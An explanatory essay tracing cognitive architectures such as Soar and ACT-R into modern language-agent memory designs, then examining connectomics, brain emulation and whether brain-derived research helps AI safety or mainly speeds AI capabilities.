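A program can solve a puzzle differently from the way people do. To learn how people solve problems, Newell and Simon asked them to think aloud. Waterman and Newell describe this method, called *protocol analysis*, in which a researcher transcribes what a person says while working on a problem and infers how the person was processing information. One problem was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. A good model had to make much the same deductions as the person, in much the same order, and run into the same dead ends.

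Newell wrote such models as *production systems*, which are sets of rules that each have a condition and an action. Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* gives a thermostat as a toy example, which Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) reproduce in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*:

- between 70° and 72°: stop
- below 32°: call for repairs and turn on the electric heater
- below 70° with the furnace off: turn on the furnace
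- above 72° with the furnace on: turn off the furnace

If the house is at 30° and the furnace is off, two of these rules apply, so the system also needs a way to choose between them. The simplest is to pick the first rule on the list that fits. A *cognitive architecture* goes much further and proposes a fixed set of memories and processing steps that select and apply knowledge in every task a mind performs.

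In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell complained that psychologists had a separate small theory for each kind of experiment, and urged them to look for one set of mechanisms that could explain all the results. A unified theory is easier to refute, because if a modeller chooses how long a rule takes to fire to fit a reading experiment, the same number has to work for mental arithmetic. The models also had to reproduce people's response times and mistakes, so a program that did the task faster or more accurately than people failed as psychology, even if it was good engineering.

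The two oldest and most widely used architectures are Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which is mainly the work of John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University. *ACT-R* stands for Adaptive Character of Thought – Rational, and *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) traces it back through earlier ACT models. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, writes that ACT-R's primary goal has been to model human behaviour, while Soar's has been to build general AI agents. Soar was therefore moving towards engineering long before language models existed.

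### How a Soar agent gets stuck and learns

Soar keeps an agent's current situation in *working memory*, including what it perceives, its goals and its intermediate results. It stores the agent's rules in a long-term *procedural memory*. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) divides each processing cycle into five phases. Suppose a robot has to reach a distant room and is standing in a hall with two doors.

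1. *Input.* The sensors add the hall and the two doors to working memory.
2. *Elaboration.* Every rule whose condition matches fires, all of them in parallel. Some rules draw conclusions, such as that a door is near enough to open. Others propose *operators*, which are possible actions, here going through door A or door B. Others add preferences between the operators.
3. *Selection.* A fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator.
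4. *Application.* Rules for the chosen operator change working memory or create a command for the motors.
5. *Output.* Soar sends the command.

If no rule prefers one door to the other, the selection phase ends in a tie. Soar treats this as an *impasse* and opens a *substate*, a separate workspace where the agent runs the same cycle on the problem of which door to choose. There it can simulate going through each door until it finds that door A leads to the right room. It then adds a preference for door A to the original state, which breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when no rule can directly carry out the selected operator, such as "clean the room".

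Soar then learns from the episode by *chunking*. It traces back through the reasoning in the substate to find which facts in the original state the result depended on. Those facts become the condition of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The next time the robot stands in that hall with the same destination, the new rule fires during elaboration, so Soar reaches no impasse and doesn't have to repeat the search. Rosenbloom and Newell had proposed chunking to explain how people improve with practice, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

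### What ACT-R remembers, and how fast

ACT-R also runs on production rules, but its account of memory has travelled furthest. Each stored fact has a *base-level activation*, which depends on every occasion when the person used it:

B = ln( Σₖ tₖ^(−d) )

Here tₖ is the time since the k-th use, and d sets how quickly each use fades. Modellers usually set d to 0.5, so each use contributes one over the square root of its age. A memory used 1 and 4 time units ago scores ln(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41. A memory used once, 100 units ago, scores ln(0.1), or about −2.3. ACT-R then adds some random noise and a boost from the current context, so that thinking about a river makes the riverside meaning of "bank" easier to recall. It retrieves the memory with the highest total activation A.

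ACT-R uses A to predict how quickly and accurately people recall a memory. The predicted retrieval time is F·e^(−A), where F is a constant. If context and noise are ignored, recalling the old memory in the example should take 15 times as long as recalling the recent one. Recall fails if A is below a threshold, and noise sometimes causes a wrong but similar memory to be retrieved instead. Experiments that measure people's recall times and errors can therefore show that the model is wrong.

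Anderson also asked why memory should work this way. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler studied the words in *New York Times* headlines. A word's chance of appearing on a given day depended on how often and how recently it had appeared before, much as human recall depends on practice and delay. Anderson's explanation is that activation estimates how likely a memory is to be needed. This explanation is at Marr's computational level, and it gives engineers some reason to use the formula even in a machine that never needs to forget.

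Laird reports that Soar takes the formula for base-level activation from ACT-R for its own store of facts, where the formula both models human recall and tends to find the fact most relevant to the current situation. This is a well-documented transfer from a model of people to an architecture for building agents. The engineering idea is older than the formula, though, since computers have long managed limited memory by discarding whatever they used least recently.

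### Pilots and tutors

TacAir-Soar, the best-known Soar program, flew simulated military aircraft. It had more than 4,500 rules implementing over 400 operators when Jones and Laird described it in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (1997). That year, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour US training exercise, according to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999).

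The program's developers wanted its behaviour to look like an expert pilot's, because it had to take part in a battle in which people were training. Military experts watched its manoeuvres, use of weapons and radio messages, and judged whether they fitted a plan a human expert might follow. The experts could not see the program's reasoning. Jones and Laird acknowledge that someone could call this test a very weak constraint on a theory of how pilots think.

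The developers still defend TacAir-Soar as a psychological model. The program got roughly the information a pilot gets from the cockpit, had similar controls, and had to act under the same time pressure. In their view, these constraints left few ways to reason successfully. They worried that it might be "too good" at some decisions. They had also expected to sacrifice realism to save computing power, but found that every change for efficiency seemed to make the program more psychologically plausible. This was their own judgement, which is weaker evidence than a match with pilots' recorded decision times would be. The architecture came from cognitive science, but the knowledge of how to fly a mission came mainly from US military experts and documents.

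ACT-R kept more of its psychology when it was turned into practical software. Anderson's group finished a version of the theory called ACT* in 1982 and started on two computer tutors the next year, one for geometry proofs and one for the programming language LISP. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) say in *Cognitive Tutors* that their main motive at first was to learn how people acquire skills. If a skill consists of production rules, getting students to behave like the rule-based model should teach them the skill.

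The tutors worked by *model tracing*. Each contained rules for solving the problems. For example, if the goal was to prove two triangles congruent, one rule set a subgoal of proving their corresponding parts congruent. At each step, the tutor generated the moves that could lead to a correct solution and did not intervene if the student made one of them. It also had "buggy" rules that reproduced common mistakes. In one LISP exercise, students had to write code that counted down from a number supplied by the user. A student who set the counter to 1 got a message that the starting value could not be a constant because it would differ each time.

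Evaluations usually found that students learned more with the tutors. In the best cases, they became at least as proficient as conventionally taught students in a third of the time. Anderson and colleagues also found that students learned in units that corresponded to single production rules, which supported the theory. A later handbook chapter, *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, credits the tutors with helping to establish production rules as a way to model skills. In this case, researchers kept testing their models against human behavior because a tutor with a wrong model of its student gives the wrong advice.

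That makes the tutors the clearest case in this history of a design taken from a theory of the mind. But Anderson and colleagues call the tutors' guiding principles only "loosely based" on ACT, and some of what worked came from trial and error. For example, they set out to imitate private human tutors, and later found that the software seemed to work better when presented as a tool.

### Language models in place of rules

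Cognitive architectures became less popular in AI over the following decades. Sumers and colleagues say this was because the architectures worked only in domains that could be described in logical terms and needed many rules written in advance. Language models reduce both problems, because they accept any text and have learned from the internet what text is likely to come next.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, or CoALA, proposes that a language model can do the job of the rules in a production system. These rules, called productions, can rewrite one string of symbols as another. If X is a prompt and Y a possible continuation, then completing the text amounts to applying the rule X → XY, and the model assigns each such rule a probability P(Y | X). On this view, prompting techniques are sequences of rules. In self-critique, for instance, the model adds an answer to a question,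 then a criticism, then a better answer. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's parameters are not readable, unlike a production system's rules.

CoALA gives an agent a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories, a design taken from Soar and the psychology behind it. *Episodic* memory holds past experiences, *semantic* memory holds facts, and *procedural* memory holds skills, including the agent's own code and the model's weights. The agent repeatedly proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

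Sumers and colleagues say they are importing principles from cognitive architectures, so their framework, CoALA, does come from research on human thought. But they used it "retrospectively" to organise agents that other people had already built and described in their own terms. The cognitive vocabulary came after those agents were designed, so it cannot have led to their design. It may have influenced later agents. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory, so the framework has at least given builders a list of parts to include.

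The list leaves out much of what made the older architectures specific. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) notes that CoALA prescribes no formal chunking and relies on prompts instead of activation formulas. *The Missing Knowledge Layer* objects that CoALA labels facts and experiences separately but has no different rules for updating them. It argues that a fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless something makes it worth keeping. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), many agents keep skills, facts and experiences as text in one store, with tags to tell them apart. Soar kept them in separate memories and enforced the boundaries in code.

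### A memory for 25 simulated characters

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built agents whose memory design has probably been copied more than any other. They put 25 characters, each controlled by a language model, in a simulated small town. When they gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the characters passed on invitations over two simulated days, and some turned up at the right time.

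The model could not take in everything that had happened to a character, so the program kept a diary in plain language and chose which entries to show it. Each entry's score is the sum of three numbers, which the program first puts on a common scale from 0 to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

*Recency* is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry. *Importance* is the language model's rating of the event, from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a divorce). *Relevance* is the similarity between the *embeddings* of the entry and the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

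This scoring resembles ACT-R's, with recency in place of base-level activation and relevance in place of the boost from context. Park and colleagues cite ACT-R, Soar and TacAir-Soar among their forerunners, but they do not derive the score from ACT-R's equations, and the two behave differently. The table compares how the effect of a single use fades under each rule, assuming both measure time in hours and leaving out ACT-R's logarithm.

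| Hours since the use | ACT-R (t^−0.5) | Recency score (0.995^t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

Memories in ACT-R fade quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas the characters' memories hardly fade for days and then vanish. ACT-R also adds up every past use, so practice makes a memory last. The recency score depends only on the latest retrieval, so an entry retrieved fifty times has no advantage over one retrieved only once if both were last retrieved at the same moment. Recency, importance and relevance are sensible things for a program to consider, and the score that combines them is best described as a reinvention by people who knew the older tradition.

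The standard of success changed as well. Park and colleagues wanted *believable* behaviour, which they compare to the illusion of life in Disney characters. They interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability. Removing the agents' access to memories, reflection or planning made the answers less believable, which is good evidence that those parts help. But the evaluators also ranked the full system above crowd workers who had written answers in character. This was a success by the standard Park and colleagues set, but by Newell's standard, a model of people that seems more human than people do fits the data poorly.

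### Agent memory in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since built many memory systems for agents. *CAMeR* (2026) divides them into those that keep the whole history in the prompt, those that search past notes by embedding, and hybrids that add a structured store. The first approach gets expensive as the history grows, and the second can miss relevant notes that are worded differently from the query. Some systems still use weighted scoring. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), for example, a language model estimates each memory's importance.

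A few systems borrow from psychology explicitly. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) combines ACT-R's base-level formula, with d typically between 0.3 and 0.7, with the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a psychologist who tested his own memory for nonsense syllables in the 1880s. Its working version adds a forgetting rate and a minimum activation, which the paper justifies as practical engineering. *FadeMem* (2026) also cites Ebbinghaus, as evidence that human memories decay exponentially, and gives efficiency as the reason to copy this decay. But Ebbinghaus's equation used the logarithm of time, and later experiments have mostly favoured curves that, like ACT-R's, flatten out more than an exponential. A developer, unlike a psychologist, can ignore this mistake if the agent works.

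Other systems take mostly names from biology. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system with six mechanisms, including sleep-phase consolidation and engram maturation (an engram is the physical trace of a memory in the brain). The consolidation that produced the reported gains works by removing duplicates. On records of software bugs, it cut the store by 58% while keeping the right items 97.2% of the time. In a test on long personal chats, the full system answered 70.1% of questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for plain retrieval from the raw history, a difference within the margin of error. The system can therefore save space with little loss of accuracy, but an engineer could have thought of removing duplicates without studying sleep.

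Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, tried to answer such questions of ancestry systematically. They compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with those of eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialised systems. They classified each resemblance by whether the newer work names the older architecture as its source, has the same structure, solves the same problem by different means, or merely looks similar. Only one of the ten, *belief–desire–intention*, a design in which an agent keeps an explicit record of what it has committed itself to, had a match with a documented line of descent. They judged that all the memory systems they matched with ACT-R solve the same problem by different means. Several of those systems learn from results what to store or delete, without using an equation for human forgetting.

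Only one person has done the coding so far, and Fan and Lan call the codes provisional. Their method also relies on citations, so it misses unacknowledged borrowings. Still, their conclusion that much of the resemblance comes from independent convergence fits the individual cases. People who build agents that run for days have to decide what the agent keeps, what it retrieves and what it does when stuck, and the designers of Soar and ACT-R had to make the same decisions.

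Fan and Lan find that the reviewed systems lack the connections older designs made between these decisions. In ACT-R, a memory's activation determines both whether it is available and how long it takes to retrieve, and the theory ties both to a choice between actions by their expected value. None of the reviewed systems has a single law of that kind. Some classify their errors and look up a remedy, some can try a fix in a protected copy of their state, and some turn successful behaviour into reusable skills, but none combines all this as Soar does. Soar turns a specific failure into a separate subproblem, then compiles the solution into a rule with the right conditions. As a hypothesis to test, Fan and Lan suggest that restoring these connections would improve agents.

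### Models fitted to human choices

Developers of nearly all these agents no longer compare them with human data. They test the agents on question-answering benchmarks and task completion, where the goal is not to reproduce human slowness and error. Some researchers are trying to bring the comparison back. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) tests language models on tasks such as associative recall alongside human baselines, and reports striking similarities in how efficiently models and people forget. It then uses this result to improve the models, with a prompting method that makes a model weigh evidence according to a human-like forgetting curve, and reports better reasoning over long tasks.

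The largest attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on the results of psychology experiments, described in ordinary language, to predict each participant's next choice. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the data covered more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur outperformed every specialised model that psychologists had built for a single task. Binz and colleagues initially presented it as the first truly unified model of human cognition, but softened the claim in the published version.

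In one respect, Centaur is what Newell asked for, a single system tested on many experiments at once. Pirolli argues that it leads away from Newell's goal, towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. A theory like ACT-R specifies the steps between question and answer, and its predicted response times and errors follow from those steps. Centaur shows that people's choices are predictable, but it does not explain what produces them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that reaches the same answers differently.

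Centaur also predicted human behaviour in tasks whose story or structure differed from those it was trained on, and its internal activations matched recordings of human brain activity better after that training than before. This makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation for its predictions. But neither the match with brain recordings nor the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's resemblance to the mouse cortex shows what procedure the system follows.

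This would not matter to a company that only needs to predict how customers will respond to a price. Psychologists can also use Centaur to find choices that it predicts and their own theories do not. But someone who hopes to improve an agent's memory by copying human memory needs a mechanism to copy. ACT-R has one that fits on a single line, whereas Centaur's is somewhere among its 70 billion parameters, and finding it would require interpretability research.

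## Brain mapping and brain emulation: useful to AI builders before they are complete?

ACT-R's equation describes how human memory behaves, but researchers who want to find the brain's own mechanism have to study brain tissue. They can start by making a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the connections between them. The most ambitious use for such a map is a *whole brain emulation*, a computer program that reproduces one entire brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Nobody is close to emulating a mammal's brain, let alone a person's. But AI developers might be able to use partial results before anyone finishes an emulation, or even a map.

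### How to map a cubic millimetre

The largest wiring diagram of mammalian brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, a piece about the size of a grain of sand. More than 150 researchers worked on it over seven years and published their findings in April 2025. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that did part of the work, describes how they went about it:

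1. *Recording.* A team at Baylor College of Medicine and Stanford recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the cube while the mouse watched films and YouTube clips.
2. *Slicing.* Allen Institute researchers cut the same cube into more than 25,000 slices, each 1/400 as thick as a human hair.
3. *Imaging.* Electron microscopes took high-resolution pictures of every slice.
4. *Tracing.* A team at Princeton used machine learning to join the pictures into a three-dimensional volume and reconstruct the cells in it.

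A connectome needs only the last three steps. The recordings show what the neurons respond to, which is hard to work out from wiring alone. The finished map contains more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons, and 523 million *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The data fill 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes. A human brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping one the same way would produce nearly two million petabytes.

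Tracing software makes mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or fusing two neighbours, so people have to check its work. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), from Google, reports that this *proofreading* and labelling the cells together still take years for a fruit fly. One of Google's tracing programs is a convolutional network, a design whose layout came from recordings of the cat's visual cortex. The program starts at a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object.

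In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and others published the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It covers a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The largest map in 2020 covered half of a female fly's brain and had 25,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 520,000 times as many as the male fly.

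Forecasts for mapping larger brains vary considerably. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, is among the more hopeful. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he wrote that it was not crazy to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer from a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a whole mouse brain in about a decade was somewhat optimistic, and called proofreading the greatest bottleneck.

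### What the wiring leaves out

A simplified model of a neuron shows how much is missing from a connectome. If rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i and Iᵢ is its input from the senses, one common equation for how the rate changes is

τᵢ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + Iᵢ )

The connectome shows which of the connection strengths wᵢⱼ are nonzero, and a synapse's size roughly indicates its strength. The connectome does not directly give the neuron's response time τᵢ, the function f that turns input into firing, or the rule by which the strengths change as the animal learns. Byrnes compares mapping the cortex to reading off a trained network's parameters, which give only indirect information about how training produced them.

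The equation also ignores other features of real neurons. Byrnes mentions chemical signals that spread outside the synapses, brain cells other than neurons, and information that a neuron may store by changing which genes are active. An emulation might need some of these and could safely omit others, but nobody can tell which without understanding what they do. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since the 1980s, but turning that map into a working emulation has proved much harder than drawing it.

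### MICrONS and its promise to machine learning

The mouse map came from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project with an openly technological purpose. It was a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* put the budget at $100 million. IARPA said in *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* that it wanted to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The programme's goals included *one-shot learning*, the ability to recognise a new kind of thing after seeing a single example.

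Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* (2016) described a project near its start. Three teams of neuroscientists and computer scientists would each study a piece of visual cortex, look for rules in its wiring and activity, and turn those rules into algorithms. By the summer of 2017, each algorithm was supposed to take one picture of an unfamiliar object and find more examples of it among thousands of unlabelled images.

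All three teams started from *analysis by synthesis*, a decades-old theory that the brain predicts what it is about to see and compares the prediction with what it then sees. They disagreed about how the brain makes the prediction. One team thought it ran something like a physics simulation, another that it assembled objects from a library of parts, and the third that it relied on learned statistics. The data were therefore meant for choosing between versions of an existing theory, which fits Gershman's doubt that data alone yield principles.

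By 2016 Andreas Tolias, who co-led one of the teams, and his colleagues had mapped connections between 11,000 pairs of neurons and found three wiring rules. Some types of cell connected mainly to their own kind, some avoided their own kind, and others connected to only a few neurons. These rules were enough to simulate the circuit fairly accurately. But Tolias told Quanta Magazine that the challenge was now to "figure out what those wiring rules mean algorithmically". In Marr's terms, the team had a finding at the implementation level and needed one at the algorithmic level. The most surprising discovery in the 2025 papers was that inhibitory cells connect to specific targets instead of damping everything nearby. To use it, an engineer would similarly need to know what this selectivity does algorithmically.

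IARPA's later summary, *MICrONS*, reports two AI results. In mid-2019 the programme produced a first proof of concept that a "neurally informed" algorithm could outperform the state of the art. By the end of the programme, the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that handled noise better in difficult visual scenes. The summary gives no figures for either result, and it describes human-like performance from a few examples only as an expectation.

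The proof of concept also came almost six years before the main papers on the wiring diagram, so it probably owed more to recordings of activity, partial maps or existing theory than to the finished map. MICrONS therefore had a documented aim of improving AI and a modest reported gain, but there is no evidence that the gain held up in large systems. The benefit of AI to brain mapping is clearer, since the map could not have been traced without machine learning.

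The quest for a learning algorithm in the data continues. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described work by Denis Turcu and Stefan Mihalas on two types of excitatory synapse found in the mouse cube. They suspect that the types correspond to two modes of learning, one that relies on information available at the synapse and one that relies on information from the whole network. In their model, training can swap between the following rules for a connection from unit i to unit j:

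Δwᵢⱼ = −η aᵢ eⱼ  (backpropagation)

Δwᵢⱼ = η aᵢ aⱼ  (Hebbian learning)

aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two units, while η (the step size) and eⱼ (unit j's share of the error) are as before. The Hebbian rule strengthens a connection whenever both units are active at the same time. A synapse could plausibly detect that, but it has no obvious way to obtain eⱼ, which depends on errors elsewhere. Both rules are decades old, so what the map added was an idea for combining them. The team was close to releasing its findings in May. The combination still has to outperform ordinary backpropagation before engineers have a reason to adopt it.

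### Could half an emulation be worse than none?

MICrONS was meant to help AI developers, but people who want whole brain emulation for its own sake might help them by accident. Some AI safety researchers would like emulation to arrive before *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A faithful emulation of a decent person would start with that person's motives, whereas nobody knows how to guarantee good motives in an AGI made another way.

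The main difficulty, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that research aimed at emulation might first lead to *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's workings without copying any particular person. Bostrom thought this could be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from first principles. He also pointed out that AGI would probably follow emulations anyway, so humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions.

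Later critics go further and argue that emulation research does harm by default until it fully succeeds. Before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they must learn to emulate parts of one, such as a patch of cortex or a single neuron over a long period. Partial emulations too weak to be useful would mean the project had made little progress, but AI developers would take powerful ones and supply the missing pieces by other means. The complete emulation, which would have human motives, would therefore come last, if at all.

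Let p be the probability that a brain emulation project achieves a full emulation before anyone builds AGI from its partial results, and q the probability that developers use those results and the full emulation comes too late. If the first outcome has benefit B and the second has harm H, the project is worthwhile only when pB > qH. If p is 1% and q is 20%, for instance, the benefit would have to be more than 20 times the harm. In the remaining 79% of cases, the project produces nothing developers want and does neither good nor harm.

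Partial emulations would almost certainly come first, because brain maps grow piece by piece and some parts are much easier to study than others. A project could try to get ahead by training its emulation to behave correctly wherever the biology is unknown. But the trained parts might not work the way a human brain does, so the program might become more capable without becoming much more human. An emulation that copied only the brain's fast electrical signals would leave out the algorithms for learning. It might pass for the person whose brain was copied for half a minute, but it could not form lasting memories and would probably be no more useful than existing language models.

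Byrnes accepts that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI. But he thinks emulation and brain-like AGI might arrive at nearly the same time if complete human connectomes are on a hard drive before anyone reaches that understanding. He admits that emulation could still take years longer, for example if chips run the brain's algorithms best in a format that doesn't suit a living person's memories, or if engineers can replace poorly understood parts of the brain with artificial ones.

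Effective secrecy would help, but it has little precedent in this field. An intelligence agency paid for the mouse cube, and anyone can now browse it online. The male fly's connectome is free to download. A secret emulation project would have to recruit specialists in microscopy, cell biology and computing, and keep its data and methods secret for many years.

The critics' weakest assumption is that developers could easily use what emulation researchers found. The closest thing to a direct test is MICrONS, which paid computer scientists to extract algorithms from the cortex while neuroscientists were still mapping it, and the reported gains were small. Critics can reply that nobody has yet understood enough of the brain to produce a partial emulation worth copying. That may be true, but then their case depends on a prediction about future discoveries, with little support from past ones.

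The downside H also depends on what AI developers would have by then without help from neuroscience. The Princeton engineer who answered Byrnes was fairly sure that AGI would arrive by other means well before whole brain emulation. If so, partial emulations may add little to systems that are already powerful, and the argument against them is much weaker. Emulation would also come too late to provide the safe head start that its supporters want.

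### Learning algorithms and social drives

Byrnes bases his support for connectomics on a distinction between kinds of brain research. In his theory, the cortex, the cerebellum and some connected regions run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, including generating the innate drives behind hunger and social behaviour.

The temporal-difference rule describes how a learner predicts the reward r, but not how r is computed. Neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards. They can do these experiments without knowing how the brain computes r, because they already know that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks. Byrnes wants to know how the brain computes r, and especially how it makes people care about one another.

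Byrnes gives research on the circuits behind human social instincts five stars out of five for its value to AI safety, but he hopes people reverse-engineer the cortex as late as possible. If they do it before they understand those circuits, developers could have learning algorithms capable of AGI and want to give them a drive to be compassionate, but not know how. This is a case for differential development within neuroscience. Byrnes thinks the field is doing the opposite, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

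Byrnes favours connectomics because he expects it to change that balance. The cortex is fairly uniform, and scientists have already described it in a vast number of papers, so he thinks more wiring data would add little to what they know about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and researchers have mostly measured those relevant to well-studied diseases, such as hunger circuits for obesity. Cheap maps would help far more there, though researchers would still have to interpret them and do further experiments.

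Recent work gives some reason to doubt that maps reveal so little about learning. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish in which a group led by Columbia University combined a connectome with other information to explain how a circuit in the hindbrain learns. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The circuit resembles the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts among the learning regions. Turcu and Mihalas's hypothesis about synapses also came from a connectome, in this case of cortex. Neither has produced a better AI system, but both show that researchers can get ideas about learning rules from a static map.

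Connectomics has also not yet revealed much about the circuits that Byrnes cares about most. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne call the fragments of mammalian cortex mapped so far "scientifically dazzling but strategically insufficient", because they omit the deep structures involved in reward, self-control and sociality. Marblestone and Payne hope that maps of these structures will help developers design better *reward functions*, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. To score language models, developers now rely partly on people's ratings of outputs. Payne works at E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping technology, so he has a professional interest in whether such maps prove useful.

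The male fly's map includes the whole brain, and biologists can compare it with female maps to study courtship and aggression. These are innate social behaviours of a sort, but Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Studying flies could show how evolution wires up a drive without showing which drives make people kind. Knowledge about reward could also make AI systems more capable. For example, artificial curiosity can help a system learn by rewarding it for exploring.

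### The same result as safety and as capability

Mineault and colleagues, who propose studying the brain at several levels at once, see a wider role for neuroscience in AI safety. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they cope with unfamiliar situations, infer what others mean and usually cooperate. Mineault and colleagues attribute these traits to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and want to transfer them to AI. They concede that people also wage war and show prejudice, and therefore recommend copying selected traits instead of whole minds.

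Eight proposals for using neuroscience have been evaluated by what each could contribute to AI safety. Models of the senses, trained on brain recordings, might make AI harder to fool with altered images. Studies of the brain's reward functions might help specify what an AI system should do, and neuroscientists' methods might help people check what it is doing. Detailed brain simulations are meant to reproduce all the relevant traits together.

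They screen for capability gains in the second of four steps, when they evaluate a proposal's impact. They prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability", but they set no numerical limit and give no test for what counts as drastic. A moderate increase can pass, and the judgement depends on forecasting how other people will use the work.

Robustness is an example of why such a forecast is hard. Mineault and colleagues count it as a safety property because a system that fails on unusual inputs can cause accidents. IARPA wanted much the same property so that software could recognise objects as well as human analysts do. The main improvement it reports from MICrONS is better performance on noisy images. The roadmap also suggests training AI on brain data so that it learns from fewer examples, which was one of IARPA's original goals. A vision system that handles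 noise well is both safer and more useful, so work labelled as safety research can still add to capabilities.

### Who is paying for brain-derived AI

Private funders are now spending more on this idea than IARPA did. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that the startup Flourish was raising money to develop energy-efficient AI. By June it had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired. Bezos provided about a fifth, and Alphabet's investment arm GV also invested. The founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who co-founded the wristband company CTRL-Labs, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive.

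Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut AI's power draw more than tenfold. It plans a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study *cortical columns*, groups of neurons that may be repeated processing units. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years and plans to offer a model that learns continuously on consumer devices before then. So far it has announced plans and funding but no result that others can test.

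The Astera Institute, a non-profit organisation, has made a longer commitment of more than $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for work on how the brain represents faces (Astera, 2025). Tsao's team will record activity from many neurons to test the idea, which Astera calls a hypothesis, that the brain combines basic units into perceptions much as a language combines words into sentences. They will then try to change what an animal or person perceives by writing patterns of activity into the brain. If the predicted change occurs, it will be stronger evidence than a correlation between a model and recordings.

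In February 2026, Astera hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its AGI research, with over $1 billion in support over the coming decade. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera co-founder McCaleb (2026) argues that companies have concentrated on making Transformers larger and neglected alternatives. McCaleb points to George's earlier company, Vicarious, which drew worldwide attention for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles websites use to keep out bots, from about as few examples as a person needs. This is some evidence that George's approach can work on a narrow task. Astera has supported brain-inspired AGI research since 2020, but McCaleb mentions no results from that work.

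Some of the gaps that Astera wants to close may also be closing without its help. McCaleb wrote that current systems could not keep coherent goals over long sequences of actions, but AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Learning from as little experience as a person needs and using less energy may be better targets for brain research.

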